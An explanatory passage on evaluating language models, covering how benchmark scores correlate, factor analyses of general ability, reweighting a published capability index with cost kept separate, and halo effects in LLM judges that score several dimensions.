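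A correlation of 0.73 still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation put about 77% of pairs of models in the same order and disagree on the rest. The figure is also partly a result of comparing old models with new ones, as this invented example shows:

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Old model 1 | 20 | 30 |
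| Old model 2 | 30 | 20 |
| New model 1 | 70 | 80 |
| New model 2 | 80 | 70 |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and writing is 0.92. But within each generation, the model with the higher mathematics score has the lower writing score. The two new models both average 75, so their averages wouldn't help a buyer choose between them. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations because of differences between generations.

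Factor analysis goes beyond comparing pairs by looking for a few hidden abilities that could explain all the correlations at once. Many studies have found one dominant ability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares the factors in leading models' scores with those in random data. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, against 1.79 in random data, while the second was weaker than in random data, at 0.91 against 1.57.

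Other analyses have found more structure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises an analysis of HELM scores for 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was correlated with the other two, at 0.43 and 0.51. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides such broad abilities further, for example by treating general language understanding and the comprehension of long documents as different skills. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting findings partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can't find an ability that none of its tests requires.

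The dominance of one factor may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when models built for reasoning appeared. The drop could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group had only four models, so it could easily be due to chance.

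*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, also looks at the variation left unexplained by the main component, which accounted for about half the variation in the ECI's data. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well on agent tasks and badly on vision and very hard mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that a developer's priorities can show up in a model's scores across benchmarks even when one number explains much of the variation.

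Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main component. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on each skill separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a buyer with an unusual task. A high index is a good sign for that task if one ability improves everything, but if developers have to work on each skill separately, a model may be poor at anything they didn't work on.

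Even where a general factor is strong, it may not identify the best model. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by estimated general ability. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the old one, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there. The new ranking depends on the researchers' statistical assumptions and isn't necessarily the right one. Still, the comparison suggests that an index works well for separating strong models from weak ones but much less well for choosing among the leaders.

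These studies mostly cover tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. They are not evidence that more skilled models are more honest or harmless, so a strong general factor is no reason to put safety results in the same index.

### Publishing the index with its parts and its cost

Publishers can print both a single index and its component scores, along with the cost of running the model. Artificial Analysis publishes its index's weights, how it grades each test, and what it costs to run each model through the index.

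This lets readers replace the weights. A company that cares mainly about office work could give that category 70% and the others 10% each. Mistral Large 4 would then score 0.7 × 40.6 + 0.1 × (18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) ≈ 34.8 instead of 26.0. To prevent a high coding score from making up for dangerous behaviour, the company could first rule out, for example, any model that breaks guardrails on more than 1% of tasks, and then use the index to rank the rest.

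It is better to leave cost out of the index. Suppose one model scores 60 and costs $4,000 to test, while another scores 57 and costs $400. A company with a few difficult questions might pay for the three extra points, but one with millions of simple requests probably wouldn't. A formula that subtracted a fixed number of points per dollar would be wrong for at least one of these companies.

Even when category scores are published alongside the total, most people will probably still quote the total, and readers can't always reproduce it from those scores. Raschka points out that Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating that goes into the official index, while the rating on its website can keep changing, so an average of the published category scores may not match the index.

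An index's components may themselves be aggregates. The AA-Briefcase rating combines success on rubric criteria with the quality of the analysis and presentation, so an attractive report can make up for weaker analysis. The cost of running an index is only a rough guide to the cost of a user's own tasks, which may be much longer or shorter. Reweighting an index also can't account for a quality that the publisher didn't measure.

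### Do separate scores measure separate qualities?

Splitting a score into dimensions helps only if each score measures the quality it is named for. A judge model's grade for one quality can be influenced by another. Psychologists call this a halo effect in people, as when a teacher gives an essay extra marks for content because the handwriting is neat.

Suppose an ideal judge would give two support models 0.7 each for correctness, but would give the polite one 0.9 for tone and the curt one 0.5. If the actual judge's correctness score is 70% correctness and 30% tone, the polite model gets 0.76 and the curt one 0.64. The report would show a 12-point difference in correctness that doesn't exist, and the curt model's developer might spend weeks looking for factual errors.

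Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, designed a way to measure this effect using texts that people had already rated on several dimensions. To test a judge's relevance scores, for instance, they:

1. Take all the texts with the same human score for relevance.
2. Divide them into those whose other qualities are about as good as their relevance and those whose other qualities are much better or worse.
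3. Do the same for every other relevance score, and combine the results into two large groups.
4. Calculate how well the judge's relevance scores correlate with the human ones in each group, and take the difference.

A judge whose scores depend only on relevance should do about equally well in both groups. If other qualities also affect its scores, it will do worse in the second group, where those qualities are misleading. For example, a correlation of 0.60 in the first group and 0.35 in the second gives a gap of 0.25.

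Li and Chaturvedi found significant gaps for every judge they tested. When judges explained their reasoning before scoring, the average gap was between 0.20 and 0.30 for news summaries and about 0.08 to 0.13 for stories. More accurate judges didn't necessarily have smaller gaps. In one example, a judge asked to rate a summary's relevance also criticised it for being disjointed, which is a matter of coherence.

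The human scores might also have a halo effect. The researchers found that annotators agreed with one another about equally well in both groups, so careless ratings are unlikely to explain the gaps. But annotators would also agree if they all let the same quality influence their scores, so the check can't rule out a shared bias.

### What separate calls change

Anthropic and Promptfoo recommend a separate judge call for each dimension, and the evidence suggests that this helps in some cases but doesn't solve the problem. The gaps above come from judges that already scored one dimension at a time. Li and Chaturvedi also tried three variations, with these average gaps across four datasets:

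| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per call | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| One per call, with an instruction to ignore the others | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| All dimensions in one call | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| One per call, with irrelevant reasoning removed | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

Separate calls clearly helped Qwen, made almost no difference for Llama and slightly hurt Gemma. Telling the judge to ignore other qualities did very little. In the last method, DimCheck, a model deletes remarks about other dimensions from the judge's reasoning, and the judge then scores the text again. This reduced the gap for all three judges with little change in their overall accuracy, but most of the gap remained. The extra editing also makes grading more expensive.

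Sunkavalli's results for separate calls look better. The Brazilian exam gives each essay five sub-scores, and those from a single call reflected a common impression of the essay. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved this effect. The two studies may differ because Sunkavalli measured how closely a judge's sub-scores moved together beyond what the essays' quality explained, while Li and Chaturvedi measured how much accuracy fell when qualities diverged. Separate calls stop a judge from copying its earlier scores, but the judge still reads the whole text each time, so a clumsy style can still affect its view of the content.

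Replacing model judges with human raters may not remove the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the effect appeared at least as strong in the model judges as in trained human raters. But when the comparison used the same scoring scheme for both, there was no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the model judges.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call also can't correct mistakes that judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether ordinary judge models read a whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people.

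On a dataset of answers to questions from an online forum, one of their baselines ignored the text and used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer. It matched 68.1% of the human labels, and no judge differed significantly from it. This result is especially awkward for anyone who reports several criteria, because a table of separate scores for such answers could look detailed and still mostly reflect who wrote them.

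Rao and Callison-Burch note that grading each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost by far less. Narrower questions seem to help more than separate calls. Li and Chaturvedi also tested FactScore, which splits a summary into small claims and checks each one against the source. Its gap was only 0.05 to 0.06, too small to be statistically significant, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for a general judge. Yes-or-no checklists gave mixed results, with smaller gaps than the general judge on news summaries but larger ones on conversations.

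A team can check its judge by editing and regrading answers, as with the test for length bias. If correct support replies score lower on correctness after someone makes them curt, tone is affecting that score. Li and Chaturvedi point out that some qualities are difficult to edit this way. It is hard, for instance, to make a summary less relevant without changing anything else about it. If a team can't grade two qualities independently, it would do better to report them as one dimension than to publish two scores that seem to confirm each other.
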